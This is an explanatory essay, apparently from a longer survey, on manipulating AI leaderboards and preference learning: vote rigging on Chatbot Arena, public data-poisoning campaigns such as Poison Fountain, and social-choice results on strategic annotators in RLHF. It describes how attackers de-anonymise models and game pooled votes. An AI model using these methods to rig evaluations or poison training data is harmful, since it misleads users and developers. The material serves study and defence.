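Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model. A high rank is good publicity, so companies and their fans have a reason to cheat.

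To cheat, a voter has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this is easy. Simple statistics about the words in an answer identified most target models with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two:

| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts, including those without a vote |
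|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the target rarely comes up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker doesn't have to wait for it. The site calculates all the scores together, so any vote can affect any model's rank. If a close rival of the target meets a third model, the attacker can lower the rival's score by voting for the third model. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred such votes improved a model's rank.

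In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the Borda count, an election method that the Bradley–Terry model resembles when it combines many people's votes. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns points for every candidate ranked below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival lower than they think it deserves. The researchers added up to 10,000 strategic votes to a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and raised some models by as many as 20 places. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

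They also found methods that need no dishonest votes. A group could write all its prompts in a language that its favourite model handles unusually well, then vote honestly. A company could enter several copies of a model that usually loses to its own but does well against rival models. Adding ten such copies lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, although most models gained one to seven places. Combining the methods raised models by up to 45 places. A rule that made honest voting each person's best choice wouldn't stop someone from gaining by choosing the prompts or the models.

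All these figures come from simulations in which the site counts every rigged vote, but Chatbot Arena had defences even before the studies appeared. It blocked bots, limited how often people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes on answers in which a model gave its name. The first group of researchers told the site about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on further protections, including a login and tests to tell humans from bots. They judge that these make an attack much more expensive. Min and colleagues, who contacted the site in September 2024, tried several defences in their simulations and still saw a need for stronger ones.

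In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful cheat's votes look like those of someone with unusual taste. Limits on each account work better against one person with a script than against a thousand fans who each cast a few votes. Rules that make honesty safe for individuals can also be weaker against groups.

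### Steakhouses and corrupted text

Some people have tried to mislead AI systems in public, with less clear results. In October 2024, Londoners on Reddit started praising Angus Steakhouse, a restaurant chain popular with tourists. They hoped search engines and chatbots would repeat the praise and send tourists there, leaving their own favorite restaurants less crowded. Posts about the chain's steak sandwiches soon appeared near the top of some Google results.

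The posts were clearly misreports, but a search engine can show a new post within days without any model learning from it. The search results therefore don't show that the joke changed a trained model or any tourist's plans.

In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain asked website owners to feed corrupted material to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The campaigners wanted to damage the models, so their aim was closer to that of the contractor who picked the worst answers than to that of the music fans. The amount of material collected would be a poor measure of the effect, because companies filter their data before training. Measuring the effect would mean comparing models trained with and without the corrupted material, which outsiders can't do for commercial models.

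The theory suggests that such campaigns have the best chance when they spread false claims about subjects that few other examples cover, such as a little-known restaurant or an invented animal. Bad advice about a common programming task has to compete with a huge number of sound examples.

### A legitimate lever or a harm to others?

Hardt and colleagues see collective action mainly as a tool for people who have little other influence. Gig workers can't negotiate with the software that ranks them, and one person's data are too small a share of the total to matter. Unknown musicians are in a similar position. In the playlist data, 10% of artists got 80% of the recommendations, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner hope coordinated fans could help some of the other 90%.

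The case for coordinated action is strongest when a system is plainly wrong about people and its owner won't fix it. In *Test-Time Collective Action*, Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) give the example of a photo-sharing site whose software mislabels some users' pictures more often than other people's, so fewer people find them. The affected users could pool their access to the site, build an imitation of its classifier, and use it to find small changes that make the real classifier label their pictures correctly. In tests on standard image collections, this closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served groups.

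Unlike most collective action, their method also doesn't require the company to retrain on the altered data. When a campaign does depend on retraining, the company can keep using older data or wait for a model that resists the change. Some campaigns avoid this problem by acting on a system already in use. Bhange and colleagues mention DoorDash drivers who agreed to decline low-paying deliveries so that the company's software would offer higher pay.

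The main objection to this kind of coordination is that it harms people who never agreed to it, most of whom won't know it happened. If 150 freelancers get credit for database skills they don't have, the freelancers who do have those skills lose work and clients hire the wrong people. People who choose a chatbot from a rigged leaderboard get a worse one, and tourists who believe the praise on Reddit end up at disappointing restaurants.

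The methods also work for people who already have plenty of influence. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists, or a famous artist with many fans, could use their method. People with little influence may even be at a disadvantage, because collective action has long suffered from free-riding, as *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes. A fan who leaves their playlists alone benefits as much as one who takes part. A record company that pays people to change their playlists has less trouble with free-riding.

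We can settle some of these cases by asking whether the group is teaching the system something true. The photo-sharing users make the classifier more accurate, as the jazz lover did when she streamed a few albums, while the freelancers with the symbol make it less accurate. This test doesn't settle the music fans' case, because there is no correct rate at which a service should recommend a new song. The fans can argue that the old recommendations were unfair to unknown artists, and the artists who lose places can object that nobody consulted them.

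## Why can't the training rule simply make honesty the best policy?

Logins and limits on votes make gaming harder, but people who could gain from misreporting their preferences still have a reason to try. A developer might prefer a training rule that gives nobody such a reason. A theorem from the 1970s shows that rules of this kind have serious defects when everyone shares one result and there are three or more possible results. The theorem is about elections, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies it to reward models, since they also combine many people's preferences.

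### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the theorem. It covers rules that collect a ranked list from each person and pick one option, without using chance or payments. If such a rule has three or more possible results, then either one person is a dictator who always gets their favourite among those results, or someone can gain by misreporting in at least one situation.

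A majority vote between two options falls under the last exception and is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. RLHF doesn't have this protection, even though annotators see just two answers at a time, because their votes together decide which of many answers gets the highest score.

A small example shows why a third option causes trouble. Clara and Tom share a smart speaker that will play folk, jazz or techno all evening, depending on how each of them ranks the three. Suppose the rule is strategyproof and can produce any of the three. Tom's menu is the set of results he can still get by varying his ranking after Clara has submitted hers. The rule must give Tom his favourite from this menu, or he could do better by lying. The menu must also include Clara's first choice, since otherwise she could sometimes get that music only by lying. By a similar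 argument, the menu depends only on her first choice.

If the rule is strategyproof, the menu can't contain exactly two kinds of music. Suppose that when Clara puts folk first, Tom can get folk or jazz but not techno. Clara's true ranking is folk, techno, jazz, and Tom's is techno, jazz, folk. If both are honest, Tom gets jazz, which Clara likes least. If she claims that techno is her favourite, techno joins the menu and Tom gets it. Clara then gets her second choice instead of her last by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

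That leaves menus with one kind of music or all three, and the size has to be the same whichever kind Clara puts first. Suppose the menu contained only folk when she put folk first, but all three kinds when she put jazz first. If her true ranking was jazz, folk, techno and Tom wanted techno, she would put folk first to avoid getting techno. So either the menu always contains only Clara's favourite, which makes her the dictator, or it always contains all three kinds, which makes Tom the dictator.

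The argument only works if people could rank the options in any order. With a thermostat, nobody who wants 18 degrees would rather have 24 than 21, so some of the rankings the argument relies on never occur. This is why setting the room to the median of the temperatures people enter can ensure that nobody gains by lying.

### Letting chance decide

Even when a lottery helps decide the outcome, only a limited class of rules makes honesty the best policy. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules in which people's rankings determine each option's probability of winning, and people care about their expected benefit. He called a rule unilateral if only one person's ballot can affect the result, and duple if only two options, fixed in advance, can ever win. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

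One such rule draws a ballot at random and picks its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A third tosses a coin to decide which of these methods to use. Gibbard considered all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to make decisions. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, describes them as either indecisive or unfair.

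Drawing a ballot from a hat can miss an obvious compromise. Suppose Clara gets a benefit of 1 from folk, 0.9 from jazz and 0 from techno, while Tom gets 1 from techno, 0.9 from jazz and 0 from folk. Drawing a ballot gives each of them 0.5 on average, but jazz would give them both 0.9. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule with at least three options must make one person an outright dictator if it never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one.

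### Why pooled comparisons work like an election

Annotators in RLHF compare answers rather than rank them, but their combined comparisons act much like rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. Here, the Borda count from the leaderboard example is essentially the average share of votes that an answer wins against the others.

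The reason lies in how the fitting works. Surprising votes pull hardest on the scores, and the fitting stops when the pulls on every answer cancel out. At that point, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it really had. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of annotators who choose *a* over *b*, then for every answer *a*

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} \;=\; \sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

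The left side is the predicted number of wins and the right side is the actual number, with each pair counted once. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score, regardless of which rivals it beat.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so the Borda count only approximates what they do. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers adopt this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

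The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three annotators each compare every pair among four answers, A to D. An answer gets one point each time an annotator picks it.

| Annotator and ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, honest: A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second annotator: B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third annotator: D, B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total if Ines is honest** | **6** | **7** | **2** | **3** |
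| Ines, strategic: A, C, D, B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total if Ines is strategic** | **6** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

B wins if everyone is honest, but A wins if Ines picks C and D over B, although she likes both less. Only two of the 18 votes have changed, and neither involves A. The other two annotators prefer B to A, so most of the group is worse off.

### Lying about something you don't care about

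A developer could try to avoid the Borda count by estimating each annotator's values separately and choosing the answer with the highest total benefit. An existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, does this while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that it isn't strategyproof either.

In the paper's example, each answer has two numerical features, which we can think of as detail and friendliness. Answer *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer *b* has (3/4, 0). The first annotator gives the features weights of (1, 0), so only detail matters to them, and the second gives weights of (0, 1). An annotator's benefit from an answer is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

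| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true benefit, weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator's true benefit, weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **True total** | **1** | **3/4** |
| First annotator's reported benefit, weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total that the learner sees** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

With honest reports, the method selects *a*. If the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, the method selects *b*. That annotator's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. The first annotator doesn't care about friendliness, but the lie works because it cancels out the second annotator's sincere liking for friendliness.

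Annotators can fake a weight through their votes, even though they never enter weights directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who is indifferent to friendliness would choose the friendlier of two equally detailed answers half the time. To pass as someone with a weight of −1 on friendliness, that annotator would have to choose the less friendly answer 73% of the time when the two differ by one unit of friendliness.

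The paper also proves that a single strategic annotator can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose there are eleven annotators and no weight can exceed 10. Ten care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about humour, also with a weight of 1. One answer scores almost 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else, so its total benefit is almost 10. The other scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for humour, and slightly more for emoji than the first answer scores for accuracy. Nobody cares about emoji, but if the eleventh annotator claims to give them a weight of 10, the second answer appears to have the higher total, so the method selects it. The true total falls from almost 10 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01.

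The liar can exaggerate a lot in this example because everyone else uses only a tenth of the scale. If the other ten cared about accuracy with the full weight of 10, the accurate answer would total almost 100 and the lie would fail. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would also defeat the lie. But rescaling doesn't fix the two-annotator example, where the false weights of (1, −1) would become about (0.71, −0.71) and *b* would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

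### The best that an honest rule can guarantee

A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to lie that existing methods create. But according to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, any such method with *k* annotators gets at most 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. That limit is 10% for ten annotators and 1% for a hundred, however much data the method has.

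The proof treats an RLHF method as a voting rule. It gives each answer its own feature, so that annotators can rank the answers in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same annotator's ranking or have at most two answers it can ever choose.

Having a dictator and being limited to two answers can both lead to bad choices. Suppose one of ten annotators is the dictator, who gets a benefit of 1 from the first answer and 0.99 from the second. The other nine get almost nothing from the first and 1 each from the second. The method picks the first answer, for a total benefit of about 1, when the second would have given 9.99. If the method can only ever choose between two answers, everyone may find both nearly worthless and love a third.

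For lotteries, the proof uses a different example. Each of the ten annotators has a favorite answer that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all rank the same compromise second, and it is worth 0.99 to each of them, for a total of 9.9. Drawing a ballot always produces someone's favorite answer, for a total of about 1. Rules that fix two answers in advance rarely include the compromise if there are many possible answers.

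A rule that chooses the compromise can give an annotator a reason to lie. Suppose the ten pet answers and the compromise are the only options, the developer uses the Borda count, and everyone ranks the first pet answer third except its owner, who ranks it first. The compromise gets 9 points from each annotator, for a total of 90. The first pet answer gets 10 points from its owner and 8 from each of the others, for a total of 82. If its owner ranks the compromise last, the compromise drops to 81 points and the pet answer wins. The liar's benefit rises from 0.99 to 1, while everyone else loses almost all of theirs. Drawing a ballot at random removes the reason to lie, but in this example it gives a total benefit of about 1 even when everyone would have been honest, which is as low as the total when the lie succeeds.

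### How far the bound reaches

The bound holds for methods that don't use chance, but the argument about lotteries has gaps. It treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictators and two-option rules, but Gibbard's unilateral rules include more than dictators. For example, a developer could draw one annotator at random and toss a coin between that person's top two answers. This rule is strategyproof, and in the example it would choose the compromise half the time, for an average total of 5.45, or 55% of the best. The average falls again if every annotator has 99 pet answers that they like slightly more than the compromise, because the coin toss then never picks it. In general, one can place the compromise at a rank that a given lottery seldom picks, but this takes many more answers than annotators.

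The other gap is that Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers only ranked ballots, which don't record how strongly people feel. The theorem also requires honesty to be best for every set of values that fits a person's ranking, a condition that Lederer relaxes. The proof of the 1/*k* bound builds its voting rule from one set of values, with two answers worth about 1 and the rest worth almost nothing. A lottery that also responds to the strength of people's preferences might not meet Gibbard's conditions.

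Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, studied lotteries of this kind. They scaled each person's benefits so that their best option is worth 1 and their worst 0. With three options and many voters, they found a strategyproof lottery whose expected total benefit is always more than 66% of the best possible total, far above 1/*k*. They also proved that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee 94%, even if it takes account of how strongly people feel.

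The guarantees get much worse as the number of options grows. For *m* options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's general rule guarantees a share of 0.37/*m*^(3/4), which is about 1.2% for 100 options. A chatbot could answer most questions in far more than 100 ways. In practice, people's opinions of one answer reveal a lot about their opinions of similar ones, and the worst cases depend on ignoring this. If they revealed nothing, guarantees this weak would be of little use.

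The bound also assumes that the learner makes one choice for everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a model that answers many two-option questions and varies its replies. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, the model gives that answer 70% of the time. Voting for the answer you like less only makes the model give it more often. The paper proves that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this setting.

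This doesn't contradict the Borda result, because the two results apply to different uses of the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume the developer looks for the highest-scoring answer among many, which is closer to the aim of RLHF. In the other setting, each question is a separate contest between two answers, so nobody can promote A by lying about B and C.

The result also requires annotators to always choose the answer they prefer. If an honest annotator would choose A only 73% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry example, they could gain by choosing it every time. The questions the model receives must resemble the ones it trained on, and each annotator's values must be a weighted sum of known features.

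A rule that makes honesty safe can still produce bad results. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting randomly chosen annotators decide can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care intensely and most people lean slightly the other way, although the losses they measured on real preferences were limited.

### From worst cases to real annotators

All these results are about what could happen. Under Gibbard's definition, a rule is manipulable if someone could gain from a lie in at least one logically possible situation. The definition doesn't cover how often such situations arise or whether anyone would recognise them. An and Du argue that classical theory can be too pessimistic, because it rules out methods that would work well on realistic data.

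Ines needed to know that B was the main rival to her favourite and that the result would be close. Suppose the other two annotators had instead ranked the answers C, B, A, D and B, C, D, A. If Ines is honest, B wins with 7 points to C's 6. If she tells the same lie as before, C wins with 7 points to B's 5, and she gets her third choice instead of her second.

Her risk is an example of a general result. A lie is safe if, across all the situations the liar considers possible, it never leaves them worse off and sometimes leaves them better off. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no safe lie under the Borda count if the tie-breaking rule is fixed. Many annotators are closer to this voter than to the theorem's worst case, since they rarely see one another's votes or know how the developer combines them.

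Even small gaps in a voter's knowledge of the other ballots can make it hard to find a useful lie. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) proves that working out whether a safe lie exists under the Borda count is NP-hard, even if the voter knows all but at most four pairwise preferences on each of the other ballots. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) finds that several other voting rules also become hard to manipulate when a few comparisons are missing.

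These obstacles are weaker than they sound. Hardness results are about worst cases, and typical cases may be easy. More importantly, an annotator only needs a lie that will probably help, not one that can't backfire. Someone who has rated thousands of answers may have a good idea which style competes with the one they like. If they think B is the likely winner and C and D have no chance, voting against B is a sensible gamble. In the two-annotator example, the first annotator only needs to suspect that the other values friendliness.

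Having many annotators protects honest reporting better than secrecy does. In the example with ten pet answers, one lie took 9 points from the compromise, which had led by 8. With 10,000 annotators, 1,000 for each pet answer, the compromise leads by 8,000 points, and a lone liar still takes away only 9. To change the result, 889 of the 1,000 annotators who favor the first answer would have to lie. Each would gain 0.01, and any who believed the others were honest would have no reason to lie.

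This protection is weaker when annotators coordinate or when only a few of them judge a subject. A large project may assign its questions about tax law or a minority language to a handful of people, each of whom could have about as much influence as Ines.

Even perfect honesty doesn't guarantee the highest total benefit. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and its users vote on whether it should mention Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users are better off and lose 1 point each from reading about grants they can't get, while the other 20% gain 50 points each. Mentioning the grants would give every 100 users a net gain of 920 points, but 80% of honest votes would go against it. The researchers proved that even if people always choose the answer they prefer, no deterministic method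 that learns only from pooled comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, because the comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not by how much. If the low-income students got the grants mentioned by exaggerating, their misreports would raise the total benefit.

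## Which rules make honesty safe without payments, and what do they give up?

The impossibility theorems assume that people may rank the options in any order. If preferences have more structure, some useful rules can make honesty each person's best choice without paying anyone. The simplest of these rules is the median.

### The median

Suppose the thermostat sets the room to the middle entry instead of the average. The five ideals are 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees, so honest entries give 21. The person who wants 24 can enter 30 or 39, but the middle entry is still 21. To change it, that person would have to enter less than 21, which would make the room colder. Likewise, if the person who wants 20 changes the setting by lying, the room can only get warmer. Nobody gains by lying, whatever the others enter.

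Groups can't gain by lying together either. To get the room above 21, someone who wants 21 or less would have to enter a higher number, and that person would end up worse off.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. He proved that, among rules that use only people's ideal points and treat everyone alike, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that take the median of people's entries and some fixed entries chosen in advance. A landlord who wants to save heat could add two permanent entries of 19. The median of the seven numbers is then 20, and honesty is still everyone's best choice.

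The drawback of the median is that it ignores how far each person's ideal is from it. Suppose three people want a room at 21 degrees and two want it at 27. The median is 21, and it would still be 21 if those two wanted 30. The average is 23.4. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, the total is 72 at the median and 43.2 at the average, so the median causes two-thirds more discomfort than necessary. If discomfort grows in proportion to distance, the median gives the lowest possible total.

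### Medians for RLHF

An AI model's answers differ in many features at once, such as detail and friendliness, and annotators reveal what they want only through noisy votes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adapts the median to this setting. As before, an annotator's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

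1. For each annotator, find the weights that make that person's votes most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set of other weights that fit the votes nearly as well. More votes make this set smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible combination gives a range of plausible medians.
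4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could answer questions, by its benefit under the least favourable of these medians. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Taking medians feature by feature is not always safe. Suppose a developer must choose between the two answers from the earlier example. Answer *a* has 1/2 unit of detail and 1/2 unit of friendliness, while *b* has 3/4 unit of detail and no friendliness. For simplicity, suppose the developer knows the reported weights exactly.

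| | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, honest | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second annotator | 0 | 1 |
| Third annotator | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Median if Maya is honest** | **0.5** | **0.4** |
| Maya, lying | 1 | −1 |
| **Median if Maya lies** | **0.5** | **0** |

If Maya is honest, *a* scores 0.45 and *b* scores 0.375, so the developer chooses *a*. If she lies, *a* drops to 0.25 and the developer chooses *b*, which raises Maya's true benefit from 0.70 to 0.75. She likes friendliness but would give some up for more detail, and lying about friendliness lets her make that trade.

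The paper rules out such trades by assuming that the available policies span a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. This means the model can reach any combination of average feature levels, including every feature at its maximum. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. Only the signs of the weights matter, so Maya gains nothing by exaggerating, and reversing a sign can only push that feature in the direction she dislikes.

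This assumption lets the method avoid the 1/*k* limit on strategyproof rules, but it is hard to satisfy. A model can't maximise both detail and brevity, for example. A developer would need features that the model can vary independently and that still capture what annotators care about. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how badly the method fails when features conflict.

### What the median method guarantees

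If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof under the box assumption. With noisy votes, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, annotator *i* can gain no more from lying than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *C* is a constant, *d* is the number of features, *k* is the number of annotators and *n* is the number of comparisons each of them makes. The factor κ is large if an annotator's comparisons give little information about some feature that a policy could change, for example if that person never saw two answers that differed in friendliness. Annotators can't influence κ through their votes because it depends only on which answers they compare. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person halves the limit.

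Annotators still have some reason to lie because noise can hide a weak preference. If two answers differed only by one unit of friendliness, an annotator with a weight of 0.05 on friendliness would choose the friendlier one about 51% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, there is a 36% chance that the annotator picks the friendlier answer less than half the time and so seems to dislike friendliness. Voting as if the weight were 1 almost eliminates this risk. Such a lie exaggerates a real preference without reversing it, and the paper proves the same limit on lost welfare whether annotators are honest or exaggerate in this way.

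That limit, measured as average benefit per annotator, is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^{*}$$

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average, and it falls as the number of annotators grows. The second is the error from estimating weights from noisy votes. Its κ* measures only how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. This term grows with *k* because the proof adds up everyone's estimation errors. Ignoring logarithms, halving both terms would take four times as many annotators and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as much data. This is an upper limit, so the method may need much less in practice.

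The first term also depends on an unstated condition. The paper's proof relies on the median and the average of the annotators' weights getting closer as more annotators join, which happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators like emoji slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% dislike them strongly, with a weight of −1. However many annotators there are, the median stays near 0.1 and the average near −0.34. The method would use as many emoji as possible when the group would be best off with as few as possible. The claim that the method approaches the best policy therefore fails when a minority cares much more than the majority.

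### Voting on each question separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and their co-authors also break the decision into independent parts, but their parts are questions instead of features. Each question the model faces is a choice between two answers. For question *z*, let α be the difference between the two answers' features and *p* the probability that the model gives the first answer. The model's impact is the average

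$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right]$$

To find out how much better off an annotator is than with a model that tosses a coin, multiply each part of the impact by the annotator's weight on that feature and add up the results. Suppose that in half of all questions, the first answer has 2 more units of detail than the other and 1 unit less of friendliness. In the other half, the first answer has 2 more units of friendliness. If the model gives the first answer 80% of the time in the first kind of question and 70% in the second, its impact is

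$$\tfrac12\left[0.3\times(2,-1)+0.2\times(0,2)\right]=(0.30,\;0.05)$$

Someone who cares only about detail, with a weight of 1, gets a benefit of 0.30, and someone who cares only about friendliness gets 0.05. These two numbers determine everyone's benefit, however many parameters the model has.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to describe every strategyproof rule. Each annotator has a menu of possible impacts that depends only on what the others report, and the rule picks that annotator's favourite from it. Tom's menu on the smart speaker worked the same way. This description is exact, but it doesn't explain how to construct the menus, and the researchers note that even for simple lotteries nobody has a full list of strategyproof rules.

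One large family of rules makes honesty safe without payments by having annotators vote on each question. A rule in this family can turn votes into probabilities in many ways, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous answer is certain to be chosen. Majority voting qualifies, as does a lottery that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. An annotator's benefit is a sum over questions, and each vote affects only its own question, so the best strategy is to vote for the preferred answer every time. Annotators can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer, because a vote records only which answer they chose.

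Unlike the median thermostat, these rules don't protect against groups of people who coordinate their lies. Suppose Ana would gain 5 points if the model answered yes to one question and lose 1 if it answered yes to another. Ben would lose 1 point from a yes to the first and gain 5 from a yes to the second, and Carl would lose 1 from each. If everyone votes honestly, the majority votes no on both questions. If Ana and Ben agree to vote yes on both, they gain 4 points each and Carl loses 2. Their lies raise the total benefit because trading votes lets them express how much they care about each question, which they can't do by voting honestly.

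The lottery that follows vote shares has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and answers as that person would want. Running a random dictatorship directly would require a separate model for each annotator, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each annotator the same average benefit as the lottery. The developer calculates the impact each annotator would like best, averages these impacts, and finds model parameters that produce the average, which is always possible either exactly or to any desired accuracy. The single model may still answer particular questions differently than the lottery would.

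### Why RLHF can be both safe and manipulable

Ordinary RLHF comes close to this lottery without anyone designing it to. Training stops when the model's choices match the annotators' votes on average for every feature. If the model then faces the same mix of questions, it has the same impact as a system that copies a randomly drawn annotator's vote on each question. This explains the earlier result that RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always vote for the answer they prefer, because RLHF then amounts to a vote on each question.

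Noisy votes change this. If an annotator honestly votes for A 73% of the time, their rate is 23 percentage points above a coin toss. Always voting for A would raise that to 50 points and more than double their influence. Someone who values A over B by 3 points already votes for A 95% of the time, so they have little to gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy votes, every annotator with any influence gains by exaggerating, and always gains more by exaggerating more.

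This is consistent with the finding in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators can manipulate RLHF, because that paper treats honest votes as noisy. When honest votes are noisy, someone who always votes the same way is lying about how strong their preference is, but without noise, the same behaviour is honest. A developer could therefore remove this kind of manipulation by asking annotators always to choose the answer they prefer, but would then no longer learn how strong their preferences are.

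### What the lottery costs on real preferences

A random dictatorship loses some benefit even when everyone is honest. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and everyone cares equally. Always choosing A is best for the group, but a random dictatorship chooses B a fifth of the time, so it achieves only 60% of the improvement over a coin toss that always choosing A would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss for four sets of real choices. They fitted weights to each person's decisions, then compared the lottery with the model that gives the highest total benefit.

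| What people chose between | Average split between majority and minority | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| AI answers (2,387 annotators) | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Groups of people to save in trolley problems | about 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

The lottery loses less benefit when people agree more. The researchers call these losses limited, which is fair compared with the unbounded loss they proved possible in the worst case, but losing a quarter of the benefit on AI answers is still substantial. If 90 people each prefer A by 1 point and 10 people each prefer B by 10 points, the group is better off with B. But the lottery picks A 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. None of the four datasets contains a conflict this lopsided.

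The figures are also uncertain. In tests on held-back choices, the fitted weights predicted 88% of the kidney choices and about 75% of the choices between AI answers, but only 60% of the trolley choices, where guessing would get 50%. Badly estimated weights can make people look more divided than they are, which would overstate the loss. The food data come from only 19 people. The method assumes that someone who chooses more consistently cares more, although they may just be more careful.

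These losses apply only to the lottery. A majority vote on each question is also strategyproof in this setting, and it would lose nothing in the 80–20 example. The researchers didn't test it on their data. When a minority cares intensely, majority vote would do even worse than the lottery, because it would choose A every time.

The lottery, ordinary RLHF and even the model with the highest total benefit each left some annotators in the AI dataset worse off than a coin-tossing model would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee everyone a minimum benefit by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. But extra weight for people who appear badly off gives others a reason to appear badly off too. The strictest minimum makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. MaxMin-RLHF tries to do this, and annotators can manipulate it by appearing badly off.

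### Honesty in large crowds

A developer may not need honesty to be exactly the best choice if lying gains people almost nothing. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, study rules under which the expected gain from lying shrinks towards zero as more people take part. They assume a person may know roughly how common each kind of report is, but not exactly what everyone else will report.

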